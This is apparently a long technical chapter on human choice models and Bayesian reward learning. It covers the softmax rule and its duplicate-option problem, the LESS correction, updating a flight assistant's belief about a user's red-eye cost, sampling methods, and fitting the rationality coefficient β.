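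The assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to McFadden, the economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that it gives similar options too much combined probability. Bierlaire gives the standard example in *Nested logit*. A commuter can go by car or by red bus, both take the same time, and only travel time affects the reward. The softmax rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If the company adds a blue bus that takes just as long, each of the three options gets 1/3, so the car drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Someone who doesn't care about the colour of a bus would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

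Changing β doesn't help, because the three rewards are equal. Replacing the Gumbel errors with independent normal ones (a probit model) doesn't help either. McFadden illustrates the problem with a choice between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. If people split 50:50 between any two of these options, a formula that depends only on each option's average value must give all three the same probability, so it can't produce the sensible answer of half for the pony and a quarter for each bicycle.

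A model can avoid this problem by representing similarity between options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and let the errors of different options be correlated. If the two buses share an error, a commuter who underrates one also underrates the other. At the time, McFadden considered the computation impractical for more than four options. A nested logit model is easier to compute. It splits the probability first between car and bus, then between the bus colours. In Ortega and Braun's formula, starting with q = 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus is enough.

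### Many similar trajectories

Duplicate options aren't a problem when a robot shows a person two clearly different paths, but the choice set implied by a demonstration is full of them, because most trajectories have countless near-copies.

Suppose a person can walk to the left or to the right of an obstacle. A robot gives equal probability to two hypotheses: that the person doesn't care, and that going left is worth 1 more to them. With one path on each side and β = 1, seeing the person go left raises the probability of the preference from 50 to 59 per cent, and seeing them go right lowers it to 35 per cent. If the programmer uses a finer grid, with 99 nearly identical paths on the right and still one on the left, going left raises the probability to 73 per cent and going right lowers it only to 49.6 per cent, although the person's behaviour is the same. Freedman, Shah and Dragan's advice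 to assume a larger choice set when in doubt can distort the robot's inferences in this way if most of the added options resemble one another.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe the same pattern as over-learning from demonstrations in sparse regions, where few other trajectories have similar features, and under-learning in dense ones. Their remedy, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of company it has:

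P(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over all trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself, and s measures how similar two trajectories are. Bobu and colleagues use a bell-shaped function that is largest when the two trajectories have identical features and falls towards zero as the features move apart. A width parameter, which they estimate from a sample of trajectories, sets how close the features must be for two trajectories to count as similar. If 99 paths have identical features and no others resemble them, each keeps 1/99 of its weight and together they count as one option. In the walking example, the updates go back to 59 and 35 per cent.

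The correction depends on which features the model includes. It gives the car 1/2 and each bus 1/4 only if some feature distinguishes cars from buses. If travel time is the only feature, the car counts as a duplicate just as the second bus does, and each option gets 1/3 again. The features therefore have to cover what makes options seem alike to people as well as what people care about.

To test whether people behave this way, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between two equally long paths, one on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. Given the first group's choices, the softmax rule predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, while LESS predicted that 47.5 per cent would. The actual figure was 41 per cent,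 which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

The second group had only 37 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 56 per cent. LESS also wrongly predicted that people would spread evenly over the three right-hand paths, when they somewhat favoured one of them. Each participant saw only one set of paths, so the 41 per cent is a share of people, not the chance that any one person would make that choice. If some people simply like going left and others like going right, adding paths on the right would leave the shares roughly unchanged, even if nobody's choice was noisy. The experiment is good evidence against using the softmax rule to predict a crowd, but weaker evidence about the errors one person makes when answering a robot's questions.

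Bobu and colleagues then tested how the difference between the models affects inference. They simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations in a grid world under each model and had the robot interpret them with both. Each model recovered the true reward better when the simulated person followed it, so LESS is an improvement only to the extent that people choose the way it assumes. LESS kept its advantage when the simulated person judged similarity using two features that the robot lacked. Bobu and colleagues treat that result with caution, because a missing feature that distinguished every option from the others would make the person's choices look like softmax choices again.

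Twelve people also guided a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug in three tasks. Such an arm can take too many paths to sum over, so the robot has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of paths. The experimenters measured how much the robot's belief depended on which sample it drew. In the task where it learned to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent beliefs with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but made no difference with 300 or 1,000.

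When the robot pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the result reversed and the softmax rule was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the few demonstrations in sparse regions dominating the robot's belief whichever sample it drew. But a consistent rule can still be inaccurate. In one simulation, the softmax robot confidently identified the right reward only because the demonstrations supporting it happened to lie in a sparse region. If the demonstrations supporting the wrong reward had been there instead, the robot would have been just as confident in that one.

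### Do the derivations describe people?

People's choices could contradict Luce's axiom or Thurstone's noisy values, but not the maximum-entropy argument. Jeon and colleagues overstate the case when they call the softmax rule equivalent to the idea that people settle for good enough. Someone who always takes the second-best of Alice's three flights falls $1 short of the best. A softmax chooser with the same average shortfall takes the best flight 44 per cent of the time, the second-best 35 per cent and the worst 22 per cent. Both settle for equally good flights on average, and the maximum-entropy argument leads to the softmax chooser only because the modeller has no grounds for expecting the other.

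Choosing the most spread-out distribution is a reasonable default for a modeller who knows only the average. A modeller who knows more, such as that two of the options are buses that differ only in colour, should use that knowledge too. Which distribution is most spread out also depends on whether the modeller counts the buses as one option or two.

The costly-thinking argument describes an idealised chooser who spends exactly the right amount of effort for a particular kind of cost. It suits Alice better when she can't be bothered to compare fares closely than when she misreads a departure time. Cundy and Filan also cite the softmax rule's practical successes in explaining how people bet and where they look in advertisements, but a useful fit there doesn't show that the rule treats similar options correctly.

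Some of the apparent noise may come from options that people can't compare, rather than from error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options they find incomparable can look imperfectly rational, because they may pick at random and reverse themselves when asked again. A softmax agent would infer from the reversals that the two rewards are nearly equal. At β = 1, with reward measured in dollars, it would then predict that a $1 discount on one option moves the split from 50:50 to 73:27, but the discount might not change the choices of a person who can't compare the options.

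Luce's axiom is difficult to test directly. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note that the classical conditions assume data on every possible choice set or every pair of options, which real datasets seldom contain. They provide conditions that work for any collection of choice sets.

Pairwise comparisons, the most common kind of query, provide especially weak evidence for distinguishing the models. Yellott reports that the ethologist Richard Dawkins published a large set of such data in 1969, and that Luce's axiom, Thurstone's normal errors and Dawkins's own threshold model all fitted it very well, because their predictions nearly coincide. If a person prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often, the three models predict that they will prefer A to C 88, 89 and 86 per cent of the time respectively. Separating the first two predictions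 would take thousands of answers to the same question. The choice between these formulas therefore matters little for a robot that asks only about pairs of clearly different options. The duplicate problem appears once the choice set grows, especially when the robot has to imagine the set itself.

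## Updating the belief, answer by answer

Given a response model, the agent can apply Bayes' rule after each answer, using the updated belief as the prior for the next answer.

### Two questions about a red-eye

Suppose the assistant knows that Alice counts a dollar of fare as a dollar, but doesn't know how many dollars avoiding a red-eye is worth to her. Call this amount w. The assistant considers three values, $0, $3 and $6, gives each a prior probability of 1/3, and assumes β = 1 per dollar.

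It first asks Alice to choose between a $6 red-eye and an $8 day flight. The day flight's reward is higher by w − 2, so the softmax rule gives it a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−(w − 2))), which is 0.119, 0.731 or 0.982 for the three values of w. She takes the day flight. The average of these probabilities under the prior is 0.611. Multiplying each probability by its prior of 1/3 and dividing by 0.611 gives the new belief.

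The assistant then offers Alice a choice between the same red-eye and an $11 day flight. The red-eye's reward is higher by 5 − w, and this time she takes the red-eye.

| | w = 0 | w = 3 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Likelihood of the first answer (day flight) | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| Belief after the first answer | 0.065 | 0.399 | 0.536 |
| Likelihood of the second answer (red-eye) | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
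| Belief after the second answer | 0.115 | 0.627 | 0.257 |

Alice's true cost is $3, but her first answer makes 6 the most probable value of w. The softmax rule makes a choice more likely the larger its advantage, so choosing the day flight always favours higher values of w over lower ones. At w = 3 the day flight is better by only $1, and she would fail to choose it about a quarter of the time, whereas at w = 6 it is better by $4 and she would almost always choose it. Her answer favours 6 over 3 by a ratio of only 1.34, because the likelihood at w = 3 is already about three quarters and no likelihood can exceed 1.

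The second answer shifts the belief toward lower values of w, since someone who would pay $6 to avoid a red-eye is unlikely to choose one. If w could take any value, the product of the two likelihoods would peak at $3.50, midway between the two price differences. The likelihood of the first answer alone would have no peak, so only the prior would keep the estimate finite.

### When answers aren't separate evidence

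Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that Alice's answers are independent given w, meaning that for any fixed value of w, knowing one answer doesn't help to predict another. The answers can still be related through w. For example, Alice's first answer lowers the assistant's estimate of the chance that she would take the red-eye over the $11 flight from 71 to 56 per cent. When the assumption holds, the order of the answers doesn't matter, because the product is the same in any order.

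Repeating a question can easily break the assumption that answers are independent given Alice's preferences. Suppose the assistant asks the first question three times and Alice takes the day flight each time. Multiplying in the same likelihood three times cuts the probability that she doesn't mind red-eyes to about 0.001. But if she remembers her first answer and sticks to it, the repeats add no information and the probability should stay at 0.065.

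If Alice tires at a known rate, the assistant can lower β for the later questions and keep multiplying the likelihoods of her answers. If it doesn't know whether she is tired, a careless answer to one question is also a reason to distrust her answers to the questions around it, so the assistant can no longer multiply a separate likelihood for each answer. Alice may also learn something between questions, for instance by taking a red-eye and finding that she sleeps well on planes, in which case her earlier answers reflect a value of w that she no longer has.

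Corrections to a robot's movements are especially likely to depend on one another, because people often use one push to fix the previous one. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) model a whole series of corrections as one choice. Their example model scores a series by the total reward of its trajectories, minus the squared distances between consecutive trajectories, and applies the softmax rule to the score. Ten people, most of whom had interacted with robots before, corrected a real robot arm in three tasks after watching the motion they were supposed to teach. The robot estimated the reward weights more accurately when it modelled the dependence between corrections than when it multiplied their separate likelihoods.

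### Grids and samples

With few weights, the agent can list the candidates and update them all exactly, as in the table. The list can be much longer than the table's three. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight-recommendation task in which the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. Each of the four weights takes one of five values, so there are at most 625 combinations, which a computer can update instantly.

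The number of combinations in a full grid grows exponentially with the number of weights. Ten values for each of four weights make 10,000 combinations, and ten values for each of ten weights make ten billion. A coarser grid is smaller, but the agent can never believe in a value between its points. For example, an assistant that considers only $0, $3 and $6 could never learn that a red-eye cost some other user $4.50.

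For more weights, the usual method is to draw a sample of weight vectors from the posterior instead of computing the probability of each one. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm does this with a random walk:

1. Start at some value of w that the prior allows.
2. Propose a nearby value w′ by adding a small random step to w.
3. Multiply the prior by the likelihoods of all the answers so far, at w′ and at w, and divide the first product by the second.
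4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay at w if the move fails.
5. Record the current value, whether or not it changed, and go back to step 2.

Suppose Alice has given her two answers, the prior is flat, and the walk is at w = 3. The product of the likelihoods is 0.644 at w = 3 and 0.264 at w = 6, so the walk accepts a proposed jump from 3 to 6 with probability 0.41. It always accepts the reverse jump. In the long run, jumps in the two directions balance only if the walk spends 0.41 times as long around 6 as around 3, which is the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The share of recorded values above 5 estimates the probability that Alice would pay more than $5 to avoid a red-eye.

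The algorithm never has to compute P(answer), the denominator in Bayes' rule, because it is the same at w and w′ and cancels in the ratio. Step 3 assumes that the algorithm is as likely to propose w′ from w as it is to propose w from w′. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the general rule, which multiplies the ratio by the probability of proposing w from w′ and divides it by the probability of proposing w′ from w.

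Successive values resemble one another, so a thousand steps contain less information than a thousand independent draws. The early values also depend on the starting point, so programmers often discard them.

### Why the posterior has one peak

A random walk can get stuck if the posterior has several separate peaks. Pairwise answers avoid this problem when the reward is a weighted sum of features. For answer i, let φᵢ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The log-likelihood of all the answers is

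log P(answers | w) = −Σ log(1 + exp(−β w · φᵢ))

Its second derivative in any direction u is

−β² Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(u · φᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to answer i. No term in the sum can be negative, so with the minus sign in front the function never curves upwards. It is concave. Adding the logarithm of the prior keeps it concave if the prior is log-concave, as a Gaussian prior is, or a uniform prior over a ball. The log posterior then has no separate peaks, and an agent that climbs uphill from anywhere will reach the top.

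The posterior's peak may still be broad in any direction the questions haven't tested. Concavity also depends on the model. The posterior can have many peaks if the reward is a neural network, or if the response model assumes that people give a fixed share of their answers at random.

When the posterior has a single peak, the agent can often replace it with a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation centers the Gaussian at the peak and sets its variance to the inverse of the log posterior's curvature there. For Alice's two answers with a flat prior, the peak is at $3.50. Each answer has probability 0.818 there and adds 0.818 × 0.182 = 0.149 to the curvature. The variance is 1/0.298 = 3.35, and the standard deviation is $1.83.

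The exact standard deviation is $2.01, so the approximation is slightly too narrow after only two answers. The error is worse in the tails, where the exact posterior gives about a 1 in 500 chance that a red-eye costs Alice more than $10 and the Gaussian gives about 1 in 5,000. An assistant that plans around rare but expensive mistakes should prefer sampling.

Variational methods also approximate the posterior, by searching a simple family of distributions for the member closest to it. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses one in a system that has to update its belief while the person waits for the next question.

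Gaussians can also describe rewards that aren't weighted sums. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process to learn a reward function from comparisons. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here it gives the rewards of any finite set of trajectories a joint Gaussian prior. The agent doesn't have to assume a linear formula, but it needs a rule for how similar the rewards of two trajectories are likely to be.

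### Learning how someone wants a car to drive

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues' 2017 work on comparisons illustrates the whole procedure well. The agent shows a person two short drives and asks which is better. In both drives, the same car starts from the same position and a second car behaves the same way. The reward is a weighted sum of five features, which cover distance to the edges of the road, keeping to a lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car (Sadigh 2017, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*).

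The likelihood is the two-option softmax rule with β = 1. The prior is uniform over the unit ball, meaning all weight vectors of length 1 or less. Rescaling w doesn't change which drive the person prefers, but it changes the predicted rate of mistakes, since halving every weight has the same effect as halving β. The agent can therefore learn something about the person's reliability as well as their tastes, but the maximum reliability it can infer depends on how the features are scaled.

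The agent samples from the posterior with an adaptive form of the Metropolis algorithm, and uses the samples to design the next question. To make sampling faster, Sadigh replaced the logistic likelihood with a simpler function,

f(w) = min(1, exp(w · φ))

where φ is again the features of the chosen drive minus those of the rejected one. Weights that agree with the answer keep their full probability, and weights that disagree lose more of it the more strongly they disagree. The function is log-concave too, but it isn't a true likelihood, because its values for the two possible answers sum to more than 1.

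In the flight example, Sadigh's function leaves 3 and 6 equally probable after Alice's first answer, at 0.468 each, because both agree with it. After the second answer the belief is 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, close to the softmax result of 0.115, 0.627 and 0.257. The shortcut discards the size of the gap, but this loss matters less once there are questions on both sides of the true value.

In simulation, an ideal user compared drives using a known set of weights. Sadigh and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each sampled weight vector and the true one, and averaged it over the belief. This score starts at 0, because the prior is symmetric, and reaches 1 when all the samples point in the true direction. After 200 questions, the belief was concentrated close to the true weights. They found that the agent learned faster than versions that didn't choose their questions actively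 or didn't build them from scratch. Since the simulated user was ideal, the test gives little evidence of how well the method works when users make mistakes.

In a small usability study, each person answered ten questions and then rated, on a seven-point scale, the driving produced by their learned weights, by a slightly altered version and by a heavily altered one. People tended to prefer the driving from their learned weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, so Sadigh didn't conclude that the method could personalise a car, and blamed the limits of the features and the simulator. The starting belief may also have contributed, because everyone began from the same reference distribution and ten answers may be too few to move the belief far from it.

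### Why a demonstration costs more to process

Each step of the random walk has to evaluate the likelihood at a new w. This takes little computation for a comparison, because the softmax denominator has only two terms. For a demonstration, the denominator has a term for everything the person could have done. If a robot makes 20 moves on a grid, with four possible directions each time, there are more than a trillion possible sequences. For an arm moving through continuous space, the sum becomes an integral.

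Metropolis-Hastings doesn't remove this denominator, Z(w), because it changes with w. For K independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_K, the ratio in step 3 is

[P(w′) exp(β Σ R(ξᵢ, w′)) / (P(w) exp(β Σ R(ξᵢ, w)))] × (Z(w) / Z(w′))^K

With linear rewards, the log posterior is still concave, because log Z(w) is convex and enters with a minus sign. However, its value is hard to compute even at a single point.

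Hoegerman and Losey compare several ways around this. One is to ignore Z(w), which is harmless only if Z(w) has the same value for every w. In their example, a robot learns from a person whether to carry a cup horizontally or vertically. If the robot ignores Z(w) and assumes a very large β, it always decides on vertical, even when the person wants horizontal.

Another option is to estimate Z(w) from a random sample of trajectories. This works well when β is low, but when β is high, a few high-reward trajectories dominate the sum, and a random sample may miss them. Replacing Z(w) with the term for the best trajectory works poorly when β is low but becomes exact as β grows.

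Hoegerman and Losey's own method removes Z(w) with a second random walk inside the first. *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2017) traces the technique, double Metropolis-Hastings, to work by Liang in 2010. Whenever the outer walk proposes w′, the inner walk generates an imaginary demonstration ξ′ from a person whose weights are w′. For one real demonstration ξ, the acceptance ratio becomes

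P(w′) P(ξ | w′) P(ξ′ | w) / (P(w) P(ξ | w) P(ξ′ | w′))

The numerator and denominator now both contain 1/(Z(w) Z(w′)), which cancels and leaves only rewards that the robot can compute. The method is still approximate because a short inner walk doesn't draw ξ′ from exactly the right distribution.

Hoegerman and Losey tested the four methods on 100 simulated people for each task, at both a low and a high β. Each person gave three demonstrations of pushing a box, closing a door or pouring coffee. Ignoring Z(w) produced the largest errors, and double Metropolis-Hastings produced the smallest. Double Metropolis-Hastings took about 20 per cent longer than the sampling and maximum methods on the cup example. It also did best in the study with ten real people, when the robot modelled the dependence between their corrections.

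### Keeping a belief or keeping one answer

Many systems keep only the best-fitting weights instead of computing the posterior. With no prior, these are the maximum-likelihood estimate, which can be absurd after only a few answers. After Alice's first answer, the best-fitting weight against a red-eye is infinite. Most systems therefore add a penalty on large weights. A penalty proportional to the squared length of w is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the fit is then the peak of the posterior.

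The peak of the belief can be the wrong basis for a decision. After the first answer, the most probable cost of a red-eye is $6, but the average is $4.41. If a day flight costs $5 more than a red-eye, an assistant that uses the peak buys the day flight, while one that maximises expected reward buys the red-eye and does 59 cents better on average.

For a one-off decision of this kind, an agent that maximises expected reward and will learn nothing more needs only the posterior mean. When rewards are linear, an option's expected reward is its reward under the average weights. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this property in their flight task to treating the beliefs about each feature as independent, but it follows from linearity alone.

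The assistant needs the rest of the distribution to decide whether to ask another question. Suppose that after both answers a day flight costs $4 more than a red-eye. The mean cost of a red-eye to Alice is now $3.43, so the assistant should buy the red-eye. But there is a 25.7 per cent chance that the true cost is $6, in which case the red-eye is worse by $2. A question that revealed w with certainty would therefore be worth 0.257 × $2, or about 51 cents, and the assistant should ask it if Alice would pay less than that to avoid the time and annoyance of answering. An assistant with only one set of weights has no reason to ask, because it doesn't record its uncertainty.

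The full belief also supports cautious planning. In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot planned for the worst of several sampled rewards. A cautious flight assistant might pay up to $6 to avoid the red-eye, accepting a lower expected reward for a smaller possible loss. All of this depends on the belief having the right width, and a wrong β makes it too narrow or too wide.

### Preferences of people who use language models

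Developers usually fit one reward function to the answers of all their labellers, so a chatbot learns an average taste. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to individuals by describing each user's reward for a reply as a weighted sum of base functions, which a neural network learns from many people's comparisons. Learning the base functions and the weights together is unstable because the problem is no longer concave. Once the base functions are fixed, a new user's weights can be found by logistic regression with a penalty, using only 10 to 20 answers. In a test with real users, people preferred the personalised replies to the default replies of GPT-4o (2024) 67 per cent of the time.

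Shenfeld and colleagues keep a single best fit, but surround it with a confidence region and ask about the pair of replies whose predicted comparison is most uncertain. The region is guaranteed to contain the true weights with at least a chosen probability, but it doesn't rank the weights inside it by probability. The curvature matrix of the penalised log-likelihood determines the region's shape, and its inverse is the covariance in a Laplace approximation, so the system already computes nearly everything it would need for a Gaussian belief.

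*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses the same kind of factorisation to build a "jury" of personal reward models that vote on a language model's possible replies. As people's values change, the system fits weights for new jurors and keeps the base functions fixed. Each juror is again a point estimate, so its vote doesn't reflect the added uncertainty when its weights were fitted to very few comparisons.

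Users can also help set the prior. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options, then confirm or edit plain-language statements of what the model would infer from the choice. Their edits set the centre of a Gaussian prior, and the system finds the weights that best fit both the prior and the choices. This lets people correct a misreading immediately, but confirming an inference isn't independent of the choice that produced it, so the system can count the same evidence twice.

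A few newer systems keep a full posterior. *GUIDE* (2026) represents its belief about a user's preference weights with particles, a collection of candidate weight vectors whose probabilities change with every answer. It updates them with the softmax rule when a user says which of two considerations matters more, and converts free-text remarks into "quasi-likelihoods", scores that it multiplies into the belief as if they were likelihoods. *GUIDE* keeps rules, such as never flying overnight before a meeting, in a separate list because no finite weight can express them. Free-text remarks are hard to calibrate because the posterior depends on how much more often a person with w = 6 would write "I hate red-eyes" than a person with w = 3, and nobody knows that ratio.

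*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) relies more on the prior. Its hidden quantity is a profile of the user's preferences on a list of criteria, and it learns from earlier users how those preferences correlate. If people who avoid red-eye flights usually avoid layovers too, an answer about one will shift the belief about the other. The updating happens outside the language model, so the model doesn't need retraining for each user.

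*BED-LLM* (2025) replaces the weights with a paragraph of text describing a person's taste in films, which it tries to infer by asking questions. In tests with 200 simulated users, its recommendations scored higher than those of a model that was only prompted to ask good questions. One language model simulated the users and another judged the recommendations, so the result may not hold for people.

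Tsvilodub and colleagues studied whether a language model can do the updating itself. In their flight task, the model sees a user choose among three flights in each of five rounds and recommends one each time. They compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model from 2024, one trained to imitate the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant and the other trained on the user's actual choices. The first matched the Bayesian recommendation 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent, while the original model was close to the one-third expected by chance.

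When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice, as a softmax chooser would. Shuffling the earlier rounds didn't significantly change its accuracy, as Bayes' rule requires. Simple classifiers could recover an approximate belief about the user's weights from the model's internal activity. Feeding that belief into the exact decision rule showed that the model made nearly the best possible use of its beliefs, so its remaining errors came mainly from errors in those beliefs. The model trained on actual choices held weaker beliefs and didn't make full use of them.

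## Setting and fitting the rationality coefficient

An agent needs a value of β to interpret an answer, but the answers don't determine β unless something else fixes the scale of the reward. The softmax rule contains β and the weights only as a product, β R(ξ) = (βw) · Φ(ξ), so doubling β and halving every weight leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. For this reason, *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) treats the noise as a fixed scale and estimates only the weights. Bierlaire gives a similar rule for nested logit models, where the modeller must fix one scale and the estimated coefficients absorb it.

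Psychologists face the same problem when they study anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure. A patient who picks the larger reward less consistently than other people may value rewards less or choose more erratically. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* calls value and noise "two sides of the same coin" in the softmax rule.

The modeller can set the scale by fixing β at 1, by fixing the length of w, or by fixing a single weight. Alice's weights use the last method, with the price weight fixed at −1. According to *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026), fixing the cost coefficient at −1 and estimating the scale is equivalent to the usual practice of fixing the noise and estimating every coefficient. Suppose a fit with β = 1 gives Alice weights of −0.8 for each dollar and −2.4 for a red-eye. Dividing both by 0.8 gives −1 and −3, with β = 0.8 per dollar. Both versions make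 the same predictions, but the second shows directly that Alice would pay $3 to avoid a red-eye.

When reward is measured in dollars, β also depends on how much the person cares about money. A wealthy traveller who never misreads a departure time but doesn't care about a few dollars will have a low β per dollar without being careless.

### Why β has units

If β is 1 per dollar, it is 0.01 for each cent. Suppose a programmer fits β = 1 with prices in dollars, then switches the fares and weights to cents without changing β. A flight that is worse by $1 is now worse by 100 units, and the model gives Alice a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ of choosing it. If she chose it by mistake even once, that answer would almost rule out her true weights. If the programmer instead used β = 0.01 with prices in dollars, the model would predict that she picks the better of the two flights 50.25% of the time,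 so the assistant would learn almost nothing from her answers.

The scale of the reward can also change less visibly, through the rate at which a robot records states. If the robot sums its features over the states of a path, recording 20 states a second instead of 10 roughly doubles every difference in reward between paths. The same β then describes a person who is about twice as sensitive to the difference between two paths, although only the recording has changed.

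*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales each reward function in its simulations until the average choice probability reaches 0.9. This makes the noise comparable between tasks whose rewards have very different sizes. The resulting β still depends on which pairs the experimenters include, since pairs with similar rewards need a higher β to reach the same average.

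### What an agent can learn from mistakes

Once the modeller has fixed β, they can infer the size of a reward gap from the error rate. At β = 1, for example, if Alice chooses the better flight 73 per cent of the time, the model implies a gap of $1.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proved that an agent sometimes needs information that error-free comparisons don't provide. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. But a person who compares the outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the agent can't learn whether to gamble from any number of these answers.

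Errors can resolve the ambiguity. At β = 0.1, the person prefers the safe outcome to the loss with probability 0.731, and prefers the win to the safe outcome with probability 0.711 if the prize is 9 and 0.750 if it is 11. An agent could compare the two error rates to work out whether to gamble, but it would need on the order of a thousand answers to do so reliably. This method also assumes that the softmax rule correctly describes the size of people's errors as well as their direction.

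Alice's assistant can measure the strength of her preference more easily by varying the fare. Even if she never made a mistake, it could find the price difference at which she switches from the day flight to the red-eye.

### The cost of a wrong β

Suppose a red-eye costs Alice $3, as before, but she slips on the first question and takes the $6 red-eye over the $8 day flight. The assistant gives values of $0, $3 and $6 equal prior probability. Its belief after the slip depends heavily on β:

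| Assumed β | w = 0 | w = 3 | w = 6 | Average w | Value of learning w exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 | $2.36 | 88 cents |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.02 | $0.78 | 29 cents |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | about 0 | $0.02 | 0.7 cents |

The last column shows how much knowing w would improve the assistant's next booking on average, assuming a day flight again costs $2 more than a red-eye. At β = 5, repeating the question and getting a correct answer would raise the probability of the true value to 0.993, but the assistant sees almost no reason to ask and books the red-eye.

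A low β instead makes the assistant need many more questions than it should. If Alice answers the first question correctly, an assistant with β = 0.2 raises the probability of her true value from 0.333 to only 0.335.

A wrong β can also bias the estimate of w, even with unlimited answers. Suppose Alice's true β is 1 and the assistant asks only about day flights that cost $2 more than the red-eye. She takes the day flight 73.1 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 1 correctly concludes that avoiding a red-eye is worth $3 to her. One that assumes β = 0.5 infers a larger difference in value between the flights from the same percentage, and concludes that avoiding a red-eye is worth $4. At β = 5 the estimate is $2.20. The errors cancel if the assistant asks equally often about price differences of $2 and $4, which are $1 below and $1 above the true value.

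*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a reward learned from a person's complete pattern of behaviour still ranks all possible policies correctly when the assumed β is wrong. No other error in the softmax model is harmless in this sense. The theorem holds because the learned reward can grow or shrink to compensate for β. In the results above, Alice's reward cannot do this because the price weight is held at −1, so the error in β distorts her trade-off between price and sleep.

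### Calibrating β on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues studied most directly whether β is worth fitting. Their method starts with a calibration phase, in which the person is given a known reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own. β is then the only unknown in the likelihood, and the robot chooses the value that makes the feedback most probable. It then uses this β to infer an unknown reward.

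Most of the experiments took place on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. A reward function gave a weight to each of four colours, and Ghosal and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at 1. There were 1,000 candidate rewards, few enough for exact inference. Calibration used four randomly chosen rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each. The robot then received five pieces of feedback about the unknown reward.

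The experiments covered three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the simulated person chose when to halt a path. For each type, they compared the fitted β with a default of 1 and with the simulated person's true β. The fitted β did about as well as the true β throughout, and it led to much lower regret than the default when the feedback was very noisy.

The average error in the fitted β was 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the type of feedback. An error of that size hardly matters if the true β is 1, but it would be more than half of a true β of 0.1.

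Regret increased when the assumed β was too high but changed little when it was too low, even though the estimated weights got worse. Ghosal and colleagues' explanation is that quite different weights can lead to the same behaviour. Too low a β is therefore a bigger problem for someone who wants to know how strongly a person feels, and not only which path to take.

#### Simulated biases

People may also make mistakes that no value of β can reproduce. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three examples: myopia (undervaluing later rewards), an extremal bias (giving too much weight to the most intense moments), and optimism or pessimism (misjudging the chances of good and bad outcomes). The simulated people made softmax choices with β = 1, but based them on biased values.

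For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and the extremal bias but not under optimism. When a person had both myopia and the extremal bias, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases. Fitting also helped with comparisons made under myopia, but made no significant difference with emergency stops made under myopia. Tests in a driving simulator gave similar results for myopia and the extremal bias.

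A lower β can help a robot learn from a biased person because it gives less weight to each misleading answer, but it doesn't correct the direction of the error. When the person was strongly optimistic, the best β varied from one reward to another, and the softmax model couldn't match the behaviour closely with any reward. When the person was extremely myopic, the model could match the behaviour well, but so many rewards fit about equally well that the robot couldn't identify the right one. A good fit during calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will recover the reward.

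#### Choosing between types of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues also let the robot choose which feedback to request, by picking the query with the highest expected information gain. When all three feedback types had the same β, demonstrations were the most informative if people were very reliable, but comparisons were more informative if people were noisy. A noisy demonstrator can choose any of many uninformative actions, whereas a comparison limits the person to two options that the robot chose for their contrast.

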